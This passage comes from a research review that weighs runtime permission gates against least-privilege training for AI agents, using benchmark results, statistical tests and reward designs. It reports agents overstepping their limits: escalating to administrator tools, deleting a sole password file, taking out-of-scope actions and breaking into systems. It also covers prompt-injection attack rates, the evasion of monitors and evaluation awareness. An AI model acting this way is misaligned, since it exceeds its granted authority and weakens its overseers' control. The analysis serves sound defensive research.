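Leong interprets a similar result cautiously. In 1,350 sandbox trials, a monitor outside the model let no agent delete a file outside its permitted scope. Leong presents this as a test that the software works as written, since the monitor's checks are deterministic and 750 of the trials ended before any model ran. When Leong tested misuse of a valid permission, 31 of 42 trials led to deletions inside the permitted scope. The monitor's definition of a violation excludes these deletions.

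An independent scorer checks outcomes, such as which accounts received money and whether the task required it. Ideally, somebody other than the gate's author writes this check before seeing the gate's results. *LabGuard* (2026) tested runtime guards for laboratory robots using an outcome check independent of the guards. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, logged violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A result above zero is more informative than zero would be, because it shows that the check could detect the guard's failures.

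If the independent scorer is a language model, its errors matter most when violations are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a trained agent with a true violation rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 2%. If the true rate with the allowlist on is 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 1.1%. The difference between the two measured rates stays about right if the scorer errs equally often with and without the allowlist, but the false flags add noise and make the allowlist seem to let through many more violations than it does.

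### Replaying a gate over stored runs

The easiest way to test a gate is to check records of an ungated agent for calls the gate would have blocked. This helps find errors in the allowlist. Yu recommends doing it before training and confirming that the gate would allow every write the user requested.

Replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the stored record contains no refusal. The agent might have given up, asked the customer, found a legitimate way to finish, or tried the payment through the browser. Each response would lead to different values of H and U.

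Ray proves that no analysis of records from ungated runs can determine what it takes to prevent all harm. He constructs two systems whose ungated runs are identical and whose calls receive identical risk scores. A blocked agent stops safely in one system but proposes a new violation in the other, so preventing all harm takes more in one than in the other.

Ray also ran an AgentDojo agent with and without a strict gate on 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 only with it. Ray attributes those 5 to the gate, saying that it blocked one call and the agent then took a different path that led to another attack. That may be right, but the same ungated setup had produced 45 successful attacks in an earlier run and 38 in this one, so ordinary variation could explain some of the 5. The gate was also a language model that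 scored each call, not an allowlist, so its error rates do not apply to allowlists. The reason for running the agent live still applies, because an allowlist can also change what the agent does next when it blocks a call.

Replay sometimes comes close to the live result. For Yu's trained model, the gate would have refused calls in 9.2% of the ungated runs, and it refused calls in 8.8% of the gated ones. But it took a live experiment to show that the two figures were close.

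### Rates near zero

Successful training makes the allowlist's benefit harder to measure. If an agent attempts a violation in 1% of tasks, a test with 100 independent tasks will show no attempts about 37% of the time. The allowlist will then appear to have drawbacks without preventing any violations.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

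p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the derivation of this approximation, known as the rule of three. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that an attacker who adapted to their defence succeeded against none of 30 targets. Even if the 30 were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%.

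*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to tests for harmful text. If a model produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts would miss it 73% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. Running one task 3,000 times gives weaker evidence, because repeated runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together. A count of zero also depends on how carefully anyone looked for failures, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask about this before applying the rule.

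The rule can still help decide whether to add a gate. Suppose a trained agent makes no attempts in 1,000 varied tasks. Its true attempt rate could be as high as 0.3%. If the gate covers 90% of attempts and loses 3% of tasks, it breaks even only when an attempt does as much harm as at least 11 lost tasks. The gate is very unlikely to be worth having against smaller harms. For larger harms, the test can't show whether the gate is worthwhile, because the true attempt rate could be anywhere between zero and 0.3%.

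Researchers can also measure the two parts of the benefit separately. They can find *c* by sending the gate scripted bad calls, much as Iyer and Suresh Babu used a scripted agent that always obeyed injections, and estimate *a* from ordinary runs of the trained agent. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a well-trained model to misbehave, but scripted calls may be easier to catch than those the trained model would produce.

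### Paired tests and resampling by task

Both cells use the same tasks, so researchers can compare them task by task, using McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes. The test uses only the tasks whose results differ between the cells. If the gate made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to have its violation with the gate on or with it off. In the invented example, the trained agent has nine tasks with a violation only when the gate is off. If there were none in the other direction, a gate with no effect would have a 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.4%, chance of producing a split at least this uneven.

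The test also determines how large an experiment has to be. If the outcome differs on five tasks, all in the gate's favour, the probability is 6.3%, which is above the conventional 5% limit. With six such tasks, it falls to 3.1%. When the gate stops nine violations per 1,000 tasks, researchers need about 670 tasks just to expect six. If a trained agent attempts violations in only 0.1% of tasks, they need about 6,700.

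For averages such as the task cost, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each task and averaging those. The variance of the difference between two cells A and B is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard in both cells, and subtracting it makes the estimate more precise. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimate without extra runs.

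Pairing does not make the tasks independent. AgentDojo combines each user task with several attacks, and an agent that handles one version of a bank task badly will probably handle the others badly too. Yu's 255 test cases come from only 23 user tasks. Miller found that allowing for such groups could make the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, three times as large. In Leong's experiment, allowing for the grouping of trials by model made the interval around the 1.21% figure 4.5 times as wide.

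The usual way to account for attacks that share a user task is a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 23 user tasks at random from the 23, allowing repeats, and includes every attack that goes with each. It then recalculates the difference between the cells, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Drawing individual cases instead would make the interval misleadingly narrow. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which studies rule-breaking by agents in simulated workplaces, uses both an exact McNemar test on matched tasks and a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of its 97 scenarios.

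McNemar's test has the same weakness when several pairs share a task. Ray's 389 pairs come from 57 user tasks, so the reported probability of about 2 in a million is probably too small. But the 34 to 5 split is lopsided enough that the conclusion would most likely still hold.

The same resampling works for the interaction, as long as it keeps each task's four outcomes together, but it does not capture variation between training runs. Yu trained three copies of the model that differed only in their random starting conditions, and the share of violating runs ranged from 9.2% to 11.0%. If a gate's benefit is under one percentage point, differences that large between training runs could matter more than the choice of test tasks.

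### Rare and severe harm

The break-even uses one value of h for every violation, but real violations differ enormously. If a_k, c_k and h_k are the attempt rate, coverage and harm for violations of type k, the condition becomes

Σ a_k × c_k × h_k > f.

Two gates with 90% coverage and the same H in every cell can prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose the trained agent makes ten attempts. Nine open an unnecessary file, each doing a tenth as much harm as a lost task, and the other empties an account, which does as much harm as 500 lost tasks. One gate might block all nine file reads but miss the account, preventing harm equal to 0.9 lost tasks while causing 30 lost tasks. Another might miss one file read but stop the account being emptied, preventing harm equal to about 501 lost tasks.

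Averages over ordinary tasks also don't account for an attacker's ability to choose the prompt. Leong's 1.21% was an average over 50 different prompts. With one fixed attack that named the protected folder, the rate was between 40% and 100% on the vulnerable models. If the attacker can choose the wording, the 40% to 100% range is the better guide to *a*.

A harm can also be too rare to appear in the test but serious enough to determine whether a gate is worth using. Suppose the assistant would empty an account once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time. If each incident counts as 500 lost tasks, the expected harm is 50 lost tasks per 1,000. A gate that stopped 90% of this harm would prevent the equivalent of 45 lost tasks while losing 30.

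## Experiments on training alone

Two groups, Yang and colleagues and Tu and Tu, trained small models for least privilege and measured how much excess authority remained for an allowlist to stop. They did not test an allowlist in these experiments. The remaining rates range from under 1% to 45%, and both extremes come from the same trained model on different tests.

### How often models overreach before training

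ToolPrivBench gives an agent up to five turns in each of its 544 scenarios. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. Higher-privilege tools succeed on the first call. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent calls a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege tool. They also record how many lower-privilege tools the agent had tried by then, which separates agents that went straight to a higher-privilege tool from those that first tried some, but not all, of the lower-privilege ones.

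Six of the eleven models tested were over-privileged in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open-weight models did worst, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use a tool that gave them administrator access or skipped a safety check than one that only affected more users or records.

Tool errors caused much of this. GPT-5.2 used an over-privileged tool in 53 scenarios, but it started with one in only 5. It escalated after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark on eight models and also ran three of them with the errors switched off. Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors,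 and escalated too early in 56.6% with them. The attempt rate therefore depends on how reliable the tools are as well as on the model, so a bank whose payment service rarely times out should see fewer needless direct debits than the benchmark suggests.

In another respect, the benchmark's headline rate is too low. It leaves out cases where an agent tries each of the three lower-privilege tools once, gets three errors and then uses a higher-privilege one, even though any of the three would have worked on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues counted these cases too. Kimi K2.5's headline rate of early escalation was 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. An allowlist containing only the three lower-privilege tools would have blocked at least one call in all of those scenarios, nearly five times as many as the headline rate implies.

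### Safety training did not teach least privilege

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested whether this kind of training also reduces over-privileged tool use, using AgentAlign, an existing method for training agents against harmful tool use. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, and its refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 85.8%. But its over-privilege rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, while its over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

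The likely explanation is that nothing in ToolPrivBench calls for a refusal. The user makes an ordinary request, such as enrolling a student in a course, and the agent has permission to use all six tools. Learning to spot a bad request does not help a model choose between two ways of carrying out a good one. Two small models and one training method are a narrow basis for a general rule, but they show that a developer cannot assume the first skill transfers to the second.

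### Training against simulated failures

Yang and colleagues wrote new training scenarios that followed the benchmark's design but did not overlap with it. They fine-tuned three small Qwen models on 1,994 worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning with another 1,199 prompts, sampling eight attempts at each. When they skipped the fine-tuning for one of the models, its reward during reinforcement learning collapsed to almost zero, probably because it could not yet produce valid tool calls often enough to learn from them.

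The reward has four levels:

| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with lower-privilege tools only | 1 |
| Tries every lower-privilege tool, then escalates | 0.3 |
| Escalates before trying every lower-privilege tool | −1 |
| Anything else, such as stopping without success | 0.1 |

The reward also includes a small adjustment for length and efficiency, between −0.6 and +0.1. The large penalty makes early escalation worse than giving up, but once each modest tool has failed once, escalating earns more than stopping to report the problem. Success with a modest tool earns the most, so an agent trained this way has a reason to retry, but it also has some reason to use the powerful tool if it thinks retrying won't work.

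After training, Qwen3-8B's over-privilege rate fell from 64.9% (about 353 scenarios) to 27.0% (147). Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of the 4B model that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. General ability hardly changed. Qwen3-8B lost 0.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and about one point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest loss was on MetaTool, a test of whether a model picks suitable tools, where Qwen3-4B's score fell from 79.4% to 76.1%. None of these tests measures how often the trained agents finish the tasks in ToolPrivBench itself.

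Training removed well over half of Qwen3-8B's early escalations, a large effect for about 3,200 training cases, but there are two reasons to discount it somewhat. First, the training environment used the same failure rule as the benchmark, with every modest tool failing on its first call and working on its second. A model could learn that rule and do well on new scenarios that share it, but real services can stay down for hours. Second, the benchmark doesn't distinguish avoiding escalation from delaying it, so a model that learned to try all three tools before escalating would also improve its score. The reward is much larger for avoiding escalation than for delaying it, so the improvement probably isn't all delay, but the 27.0% figure doesn't show how much of it is.

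GPT-5.2, which had none of this training, was over-privileged in 9.7% of scenarios. A developer who is free to choose a model may therefore gain more by using one like GPT-5.2 than by training a small one.

### What a 34-point gain consists of

Tu and Tu report a much larger success on their own tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks involving terminal commands and MCP tools, using the six-part authority score and the sufficient-authority envelope described earlier. Their system scores each action from the command's text before it runs and from its observed effects afterwards, then keeps the higher value in each dimension. A command that looks harmless but changes ten files gets a high score, and so does a dangerous command that the system blocked.

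The main measure is safe success, which requires the agent to complete the task, gather enough evidence for its answer, leave the environment in exactly the required state, and cause no excess-authority event. On 500 tasks held out from training, which each model attempted four or eight times, safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Excess-authority events fell from 4.56% of runs to 0.79%.

These two changes are very different in size, and simple arithmetic shows why. The trained model had 988 more safe successes than the base model, and the published figures give the rest by addition and subtraction:

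| Runs, out of 2,896 | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 1,996 | 2,875 | +879 |
| Completed it with excess authority | 132 | 23 | −109 |
| Safe success | 1,864 | 2,852 | +988 |

Of the 988 additional safe successes, 879 (89%) came from completing more tasks and 109 from using less authority. The training mainly taught the model to finish tasks in this environment, which rules out the possibility that it became safer by doing nothing. But the 34-point gain is a poor measure of how many violations would remain for a gate to stop.

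The share of completed runs with an excess-authority event still fell substantially, from 6.6% to 0.8%. These figures leave out any events in failed runs, of which the base model had 900 and the trained model 21. Even if all 21 involved excess authority, the trained model's overall rate would be 1.5%. The base model's true rate could be well above 4.56%, so the published comparison may understate how much training reduced excess authority.

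The reward helps explain the emphasis on completion. Success and evidence together are worth up to 0.80, while the penalty for excess privilege has a weight of only 0.20. There are also a bonus for correctly handing a problem to a human and penalties for forbidden reads, malformed actions, and long or repetitive runs, each with a weight of at most 0.12. Suppose the bank assistant pays the bill with all the evidence it needs but sets up a direct debit to do so, and its excess privilege measures 0.8 (an invented figure). The run earns 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, while a careful run that gathers the evidence but fails to pay earns 0.20. An over-privileged success thus scores much higher than a harmless failure, whereas Yang and colleagues put early escalation at the bottom of their scale.

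By contrast, if the system had blocked the direct debit and rated its severity at 1, the 0.75 penalty would have cancelled nearly all of the run's reward. The strongest deterrent in training is therefore itself a kind of gate. Yu went further and trained a model on a gate's verdicts.

The 98.48% also comes from the best of three training runs, which differed only in their random seed. On a smaller set of 206 tasks, the three trained models reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe success, against 61.7% for the base model. Tu and Tu chose the 97.6% model for the full evaluation. Those 206 tasks were among the 500 used for the headline result, which gave that model a small advantage. The three models averaged about 90%, which is probably a fairer guide to what another developer would get from a single run. The two weaker models sometimes wrote malformed arguments for MCP tools they had not seen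 in training, and Tu and Tu suggest that some fine-tuning beforehand would have prevented this.

### From familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones

The held-out tasks included 200 from families that were absent from the training set, such as new kinds of messaging tool. On these tasks, the trained model had 1,020 safe successes in 1,020 runs, while the base model had 689. The base model also pursued planted lures 79 times and tried to read forbidden files 52 times, while the trained model did neither.

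This result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the new task families had a lot in common with the old ones. Both ran through the same broker under the same conventions, and Tu and Tu generated both from structured templates. All 23 of the trained model's excess-authority events occurred in the task families it had trained on, which suggests that the new families were easier. The model made 98% of its eventual improvement in the first 500 of 1,500 training steps, which Tu and Tu take as a sign that their tasks were not varied enough.

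ToolPrivBench was a harder test of transfer because somebody else had written it. With its default prompt, the base model was over-privileged in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained model in 45.0%. Training that had cut excess authority to under 1% in one environment had no detectable effect on this benchmark.

The two environments test different skills. Tu and Tu's tasks may require a powerful action, so the agent has to judge how much authority the job needs. In ToolPrivBench, a modest tool is always enough, and the agent has to keep trying it after an error. The model evidently learned one of these skills without the other, though they may look alike to someone choosing a bank assistant.

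The value of an allowlist depends heavily on which of these rates applies. The invented gate from the earlier example blocks 90% of attempts and loses 3% of tasks. At the trained model's 0.79% rate, a violation must be at least as bad as 4.2 lost tasks for the gate to be worth having. At its 45.0% rate on ToolPrivBench, the threshold falls to 0.07 lost tasks. ToolPrivBench exaggerates the contrast by making every lower-privilege tool fail at first, and a needless administrator call in a simulation may do less harm than a payment to a fraudster. Even so, a developer who relied on the low rate and then connected the agent to unfamiliar tools could badly underestimate how many violations a gate would block.

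Both models showed more restraint when the prompt told them to prefer the least privilege. The base model's rate fell to 41.2% and the trained model's to 37.9%. Tu and Tu think the trained model had learned the behaviour but needed to be told when to apply it. That is possible, but a model that had only become better at following instructions would produce the same pattern.

They then trained the model on another 400 tasks. Half were new tasks resembling ToolPrivBench, with temporary errors to retry and tempting shortcuts to avoid. The other half came from the original set, to keep the model from forgetting it. Over-privilege on ToolPrivBench fell from 45.0% to 38.1% under the default prompt and from 37.9% to 26.7% under the least-privilege prompt. Completed scenarios under the default prompt rose from 514 to 533, so the model had not just become passive. On separate test tasks built around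 shortcuts, safe successes rose from 8 of 64 to all 64. Results on the original 500 tasks stayed about the same.

Tu and Tu present this as evidence that their framework generalises. It shows that the same scoring and reward can teach a new kind of restraint. It is weaker evidence that learned restraint spreads by itself, because they wrote the new tasks after seeing where the model had failed and in the style of the benchmark that exposed the failure. They checked for direct copies of benchmark scenarios, which addresses memorisation but not the resemblance in style. A developer could repeat this process for every weakness found in testing. A gate would then have to deal with the weaknesses nobody has found, and Tu and Tu's results cannot show how many it would stop, because their broker was always on.

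### Showing each tool's privilege

Retraining needs access to a model's weights, which most developers who use commercial models do not have. Parkinson and colleagues instead gave the agent written guidance, which it could ignore. They added a short note to each tool's description, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 9/10]", and one sentence to the prompt explaining the notes. They also tested a plain instruction to follow least privilege, both alone and combined with the notes.

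The notes alone reduced early escalation on every model that had much of it to begin with. The largest fall was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. The effect depended on the notes' content. Notes in the same format that gave a typical response time instead of a privilege level did not significantly reduce early escalation on any model and significantly increased it on two.

But most of the improvement came from escalating later, not less often. On Qwen3.5-397B, early escalation fell by 19.3 points, while escalation after trying all three modest tools rose by 15.1. In one scenario, for example, the agent had to publish an article. With no notes, the model tried one modest tool, got an error and escalated to a powerful one. With notes, it tried all three modest tools before escalating to the same powerful tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool and published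 the article.

Combining the notes and the instruction gave the best results on most models, as these percentages of scenarios show. The first figure in each pair is for the default prompt, and the second is for the combination.

| Model | Early escalation | Any use of a higher-privilege tool | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 → 16.2 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 6.4 → 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
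| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

The larger models rarely escalated early, but the middle column shows that several of them still used higher-privilege tools in many scenarios. Kimi K2.5 did so in more than half. All of those calls were avoidable, and an allowlist could have refused them.

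A low escalation rate can also result from a model failing to finish its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only a fifth of the scenarios under the default prompt. It usually tried each less powerful tool once, received three errors, and then stopped and told the user, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This counts as a failure in the scoring, though many users would prefer it to an administrator override. Llama-3.1-8B is a worse case because, although the notes cut its early escalations from 12.9% to 3.9%, its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it began calling tools that did not exist.

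On Qwen3-8B, the notes and the instruction reduced early escalation to 16.2%, while Yang and colleagues' training reduced it to 27.0%. These results aren't fairly comparable because the two groups ran the model differently and had different untrained rates (56.6% and 64.9%). When Yang and colleagues compared their training with the same written instruction, training did better, and the instruction lost much of its effect as errors accumulated. Combining the two approaches may well work better than using either alone. Tu and Tu's model improved most with both the extra training and a least-privilege prompt, but Parkinson and colleagues did not test a model trained for least privilege.

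The notes also depend on someone labelling the tools correctly. In the main experiment, the cost labels perfectly separated modest from powerful tools in every scenario. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the benefit on the two models tested this way. That makes the method fairly tolerant of honest mistakes, but it also means a model may follow a false label, so an attacker who could edit tool descriptions might make a dangerous tool appear low-cost.

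### Newer and larger models

Many deployed agents run on much stronger models than the small ones that are convenient for experiments. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their benchmark concerns skills, which are written modules that tell an agent how to do a type of job and what its limits are. In the first task, the model must choose the least powerful adequate skill from a list of 20. In the second, it receives an assigned skill with the full document and must say which of about 60 tools it would use.

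On skill choice, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. On tool choice, the models went beyond the minimum in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. Wording had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.8% of tool-choice cases when the right answer was fairly plain, and 78.9% when a broader tool would have saved it from filling in some details. Stronger models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

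These rates are probably too high to use as attempt rates. In the second task, Li and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the minimal set, even if that tool is no more powerful than those in the set. The models listed tools but never ran them, and in the skill-choice task they were not told to prefer the least privilege. The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-privileged in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, while its over-privilege rate for tool choice in Li and colleagues' study was 56.0%.

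The benefit of Tu and Tu's training transferred slightly to this benchmark. On the 1,250 tool-choice items where every model gave a readable answer, over-privilege fell from 43.3% to 40.7%. The 400 extra tasks, which had helped on ToolPrivBench, made no significant difference here.

*ScopeBench (2026)* tests a harder situation, using security tasks in which the agent can reach its target only by leaving the scope it was given. An agent that tries the permitted routes, fails and stops has behaved correctly. ToolPrivBench doesn't test whether agents stop in this situation, because a lower-privilege tool always works on the second attempt.

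OpenAI built a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when run without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when given a difficult or impossible task. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was 0%. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the composition of the original data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

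There are good reasons to doubt that the zero holds everywhere, so a gate may still have actions to catch. Unless Sol's rate was already tiny, half as many flags is still a considerable number across 54,000 tasks. OpenAI warns that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, limits how far the results apply to other settings. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks through a target's software suppliers, even when the task's scope was stated explicitly.

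Why a model holds back matters as well as how often it does. *Permitted but Unauthorized (2026)* studied groups of agents whose technical permissions were wider than the jobs delegated to them. No agent overstepped its job unless the forbidden action appeared in its list of options. A competitive goal made agents overstep, and stating the payoff made them do it more. Some newer models declined, but not reliably, and not because the action was outside their job. A model that declines because it sees nothing to gain may overstep once the gain is clear, and a test without that incentive would not reveal this.

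### When nobody states the limits

Most tests tell the agent the limits of its authority, but users often don't. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that statement. They wrote 500 harmless requests for coding agents, such as tidying a folder, and tested them in about 7,500 runs across four products with any permission gate disabled. In one example, the folder contained obvious rubbish and an old file holding the only copy of a company's database password. Three of the four products deleted the password file along with the rubbish.

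Each request came in two versions that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. On the paired scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its scope when the paragraph was included, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was removed. Removing the paragraph raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model the products had in common. A test that states the limits may therefore measure whether an agent obeys them but miss whether it can work out sensible limits for itself.

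The surrounding software made at least as much difference as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask the user before continuing. An attempt rate measured in one product may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even with the same model.

Least-privilege training seems to reduce this dependence on instructions, at least with familiar tools. Tu and Tu trained their model with a long prompt that included reminders about least privilege, so they also tested it without the reminders. In 1,648 runs, excess-authority events rose from about 12 with the full prompt to 16 without the reminders and 24 with a one-line prompt, which doubled the rate but kept it under 1.5%. On ToolPrivBench, where the tools were unfamiliar and kept failing, the same model showed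 more restraint than the untrained one only when given an explicit instruction.

A low attempt rate is therefore most believable when the agent uses the kinds of tools it trained on, those tools work, and the user has stated the limits. A developer deciding whether to add an allowlist should measure the rate in the product that will run the agent, with some tools failing and with requests as vague as the ones customers send.

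## Experiments that switch the gate off and on for trained agents

Yu compared the same trained agent with a gate off and on, using AgentDojo tasks, which neither Tu and Tu nor Yang and colleagues did. Yu's method, policy-verified self-training, uses the gate's own decisions as the training signal, and the agent then works behind that gate. This limits how far the results apply to agents that learned restraint in some other way.

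### A gate that tracks where facts came from

Yu used AgentDojo's banking, travel and workspace suites and wrote a one-page security policy for each, because the benchmark has none. The compiler from *NOMOS* turned each policy into three or four rules. The first banking rule blocks a password change unless the user supplied the new password. The second blocks payments to unknown recipients, and the third blocks payments and account changes the user has not asked for.

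These rules depend on where each piece of text came from, so before every call the gate rebuilds a record of the conversation that separates the user's words from text returned by tools. The record also lists the people and companies in the sender and recipient fields of past transactions, and any source the user told the agent to consult. Text from a tool never moves into the user's part of the record, so a payee named only in a bill fails the recipient rule, whether it is R. Dale or City Power.

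This gate is looser than a deny-by-default allowlist because tools that no rule mentions, such as the workspace suite's file-creation tool, run unchecked. A strict allowlist would probably stop more unwanted calls, but also more wanted ones.

### From refused calls to training pairs

The model was Qwen3-8B, the small open-weight model that did worst on ToolPrivBench. Yu reserved 23 of the 76 user tasks for testing. On the others, the model made four attempts at each case, with and without attacks, for 2,351 runs in all. The gate was off during these runs, and Yu later ran it on the records to find the calls it would have blocked.

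Training had two stages. The first fine-tuned the model on 158 runs that completed the task without a refused call. The second used preference optimisation on 113 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair from the same task. The preferred run also completed the task without a refused call, while the rejected run contained one. Yu cut off the rejected run right after the turn with that call. For the bank assistant, a rejected run would end with the payment to R. Dale, so the training would discourage that payment rather than whatever the assistant did next.

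Almost any preference training might make a model more timid, so Yu repeated the second stage with other kinds of rejected examples, keeping the preferred runs and the starting model the same. The results are percentages of test runs under attack with the gate off. A violating run contains at least one call the gate would refuse.

| Rejected examples | Violating runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
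|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| None (first stage only) | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Runs with a refused call | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Any failed run | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| Failed runs without a violation | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |

The last row comes from a single training run, and the other trained rows are averages of three. The model committed fewer violations when more of its rejected examples contained a violation. About half of the "any failed run" examples contained one, and that version ended roughly midway between the version where none did and the version where all did. The version without violations in its rejected examples also had fewer pairs (73), but a test with 73 gate-selected pairs worked as well as the full 113. The content of the examples therefore seems to explain most of the difference.

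Cutting the rejected run at the right place may also help. When Yu cut the same runs at a random turn, 16.9% of test runs contained a violation, compared with 9.2% for the matching model. Yu trained each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

### The four cells

Yu tested four models with the gate on: the untrained model, the model after its first training stage, one of the three fully trained copies, and the control whose rejected examples contained no violation. The last column shows the drop in completed tasks divided by the drop in successful attacks.

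| Model | Successful attacks (%), gate off → on | Tasks completed (%), gate off → on | Runs with a refusal (%), gate on | Tasks lost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.4 → 0.0 | 35.5 → 32.2 | 39.2 | 0.3 |
| First stage only | 5.2 → 0.0 | 41.0 → 37.8 | 29.1 | 0.6 |
| Control | 6.9 → 0.4 | 40.1 → 39.5 | 31.8 | 0.1 |
| Fully trained | 0.4 → 0.0 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 8.8 | 10 |

For the untrained model, the gate is worth having if a successful attack is at least about a third as bad as a failed task. After full training, the attack has to be at least ten times as bad as a failed task. The interaction between training and the gate is 12.0 percentage points, so training had removed nearly everything the gate would have stopped.

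The figure of ten tasks per attack is uncertain, however, because it rests on a single successful attack (0.4%) in about 250 runs of one trained copy. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.01% and 2.2%. With the same loss of tasks, the ratio could be anything from about two lost tasks per attack to several hundred. Some long workspace tasks also exceeded the model's limit on text length, so Yu repeated the gate-off comparison on the 230 cases that every version could process. The same trained copy let no attacks through on those cases, which leaves the ratio undefined.

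The loss in task performance is also uncertain. Four points is about ten runs, and each workspace task appears with 14 different attacks, so a single task that the agent could no longer finish could explain the whole loss. The control lost only 0.6 points even though the gate refused calls in 31.8% of its runs, while the fully trained model lost 4.0 points with refusals in 8.8%. Unless those few refusals were unusually damaging, some of the difference is probably noise.

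All of these runs contained an attack, but most ordinary tasks do not. If only one task in 100 did, the gate would stop a hundredth as many attacks per task. If it still prevented the agent from completing as many tasks, the number of tasks lost per attack stopped would rise to about 27 for the untrained model and 1,000 for the trained one. A gate may well block fewer tasks when nobody is attacking, so the loss has to be measured on ordinary requests before a bank could apply these ratios to its own customers.

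### Attacks or rule violations

The break-even depends on whether the outcome is a successful attack or a broken rule. In 23 of 250 ungated runs (9.2%), the trained model made a call that the gate would refuse. With the gate on, no such call can run, so the gate prevents 23 violations for about ten lost tasks, or 0.4 tasks per violation. With the same agent, gate and test runs, the break-even for successful attacks is 10 tasks per attack.

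Only one ungated run ended in a successful attack, so at least 22 of the 23 runs with forbidden calls did not achieve what the attacker wanted. In those runs, the agent may have taken one step of an attack and stopped, made a call that failed, or done something the user wanted but the rules did not allow.

All 23 runs were in the workspace suite, with none in banking or travel. Judging from Yu's counts of refused calls by tool, the agent tried to create calendar events in about 14 of them and to delete files in about 9. These runs matter because deleting a file the user never mentioned could be serious even if it did not complete the attack, but they are not equivalent to 23 stolen payments.

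### How many refusals were mistakes

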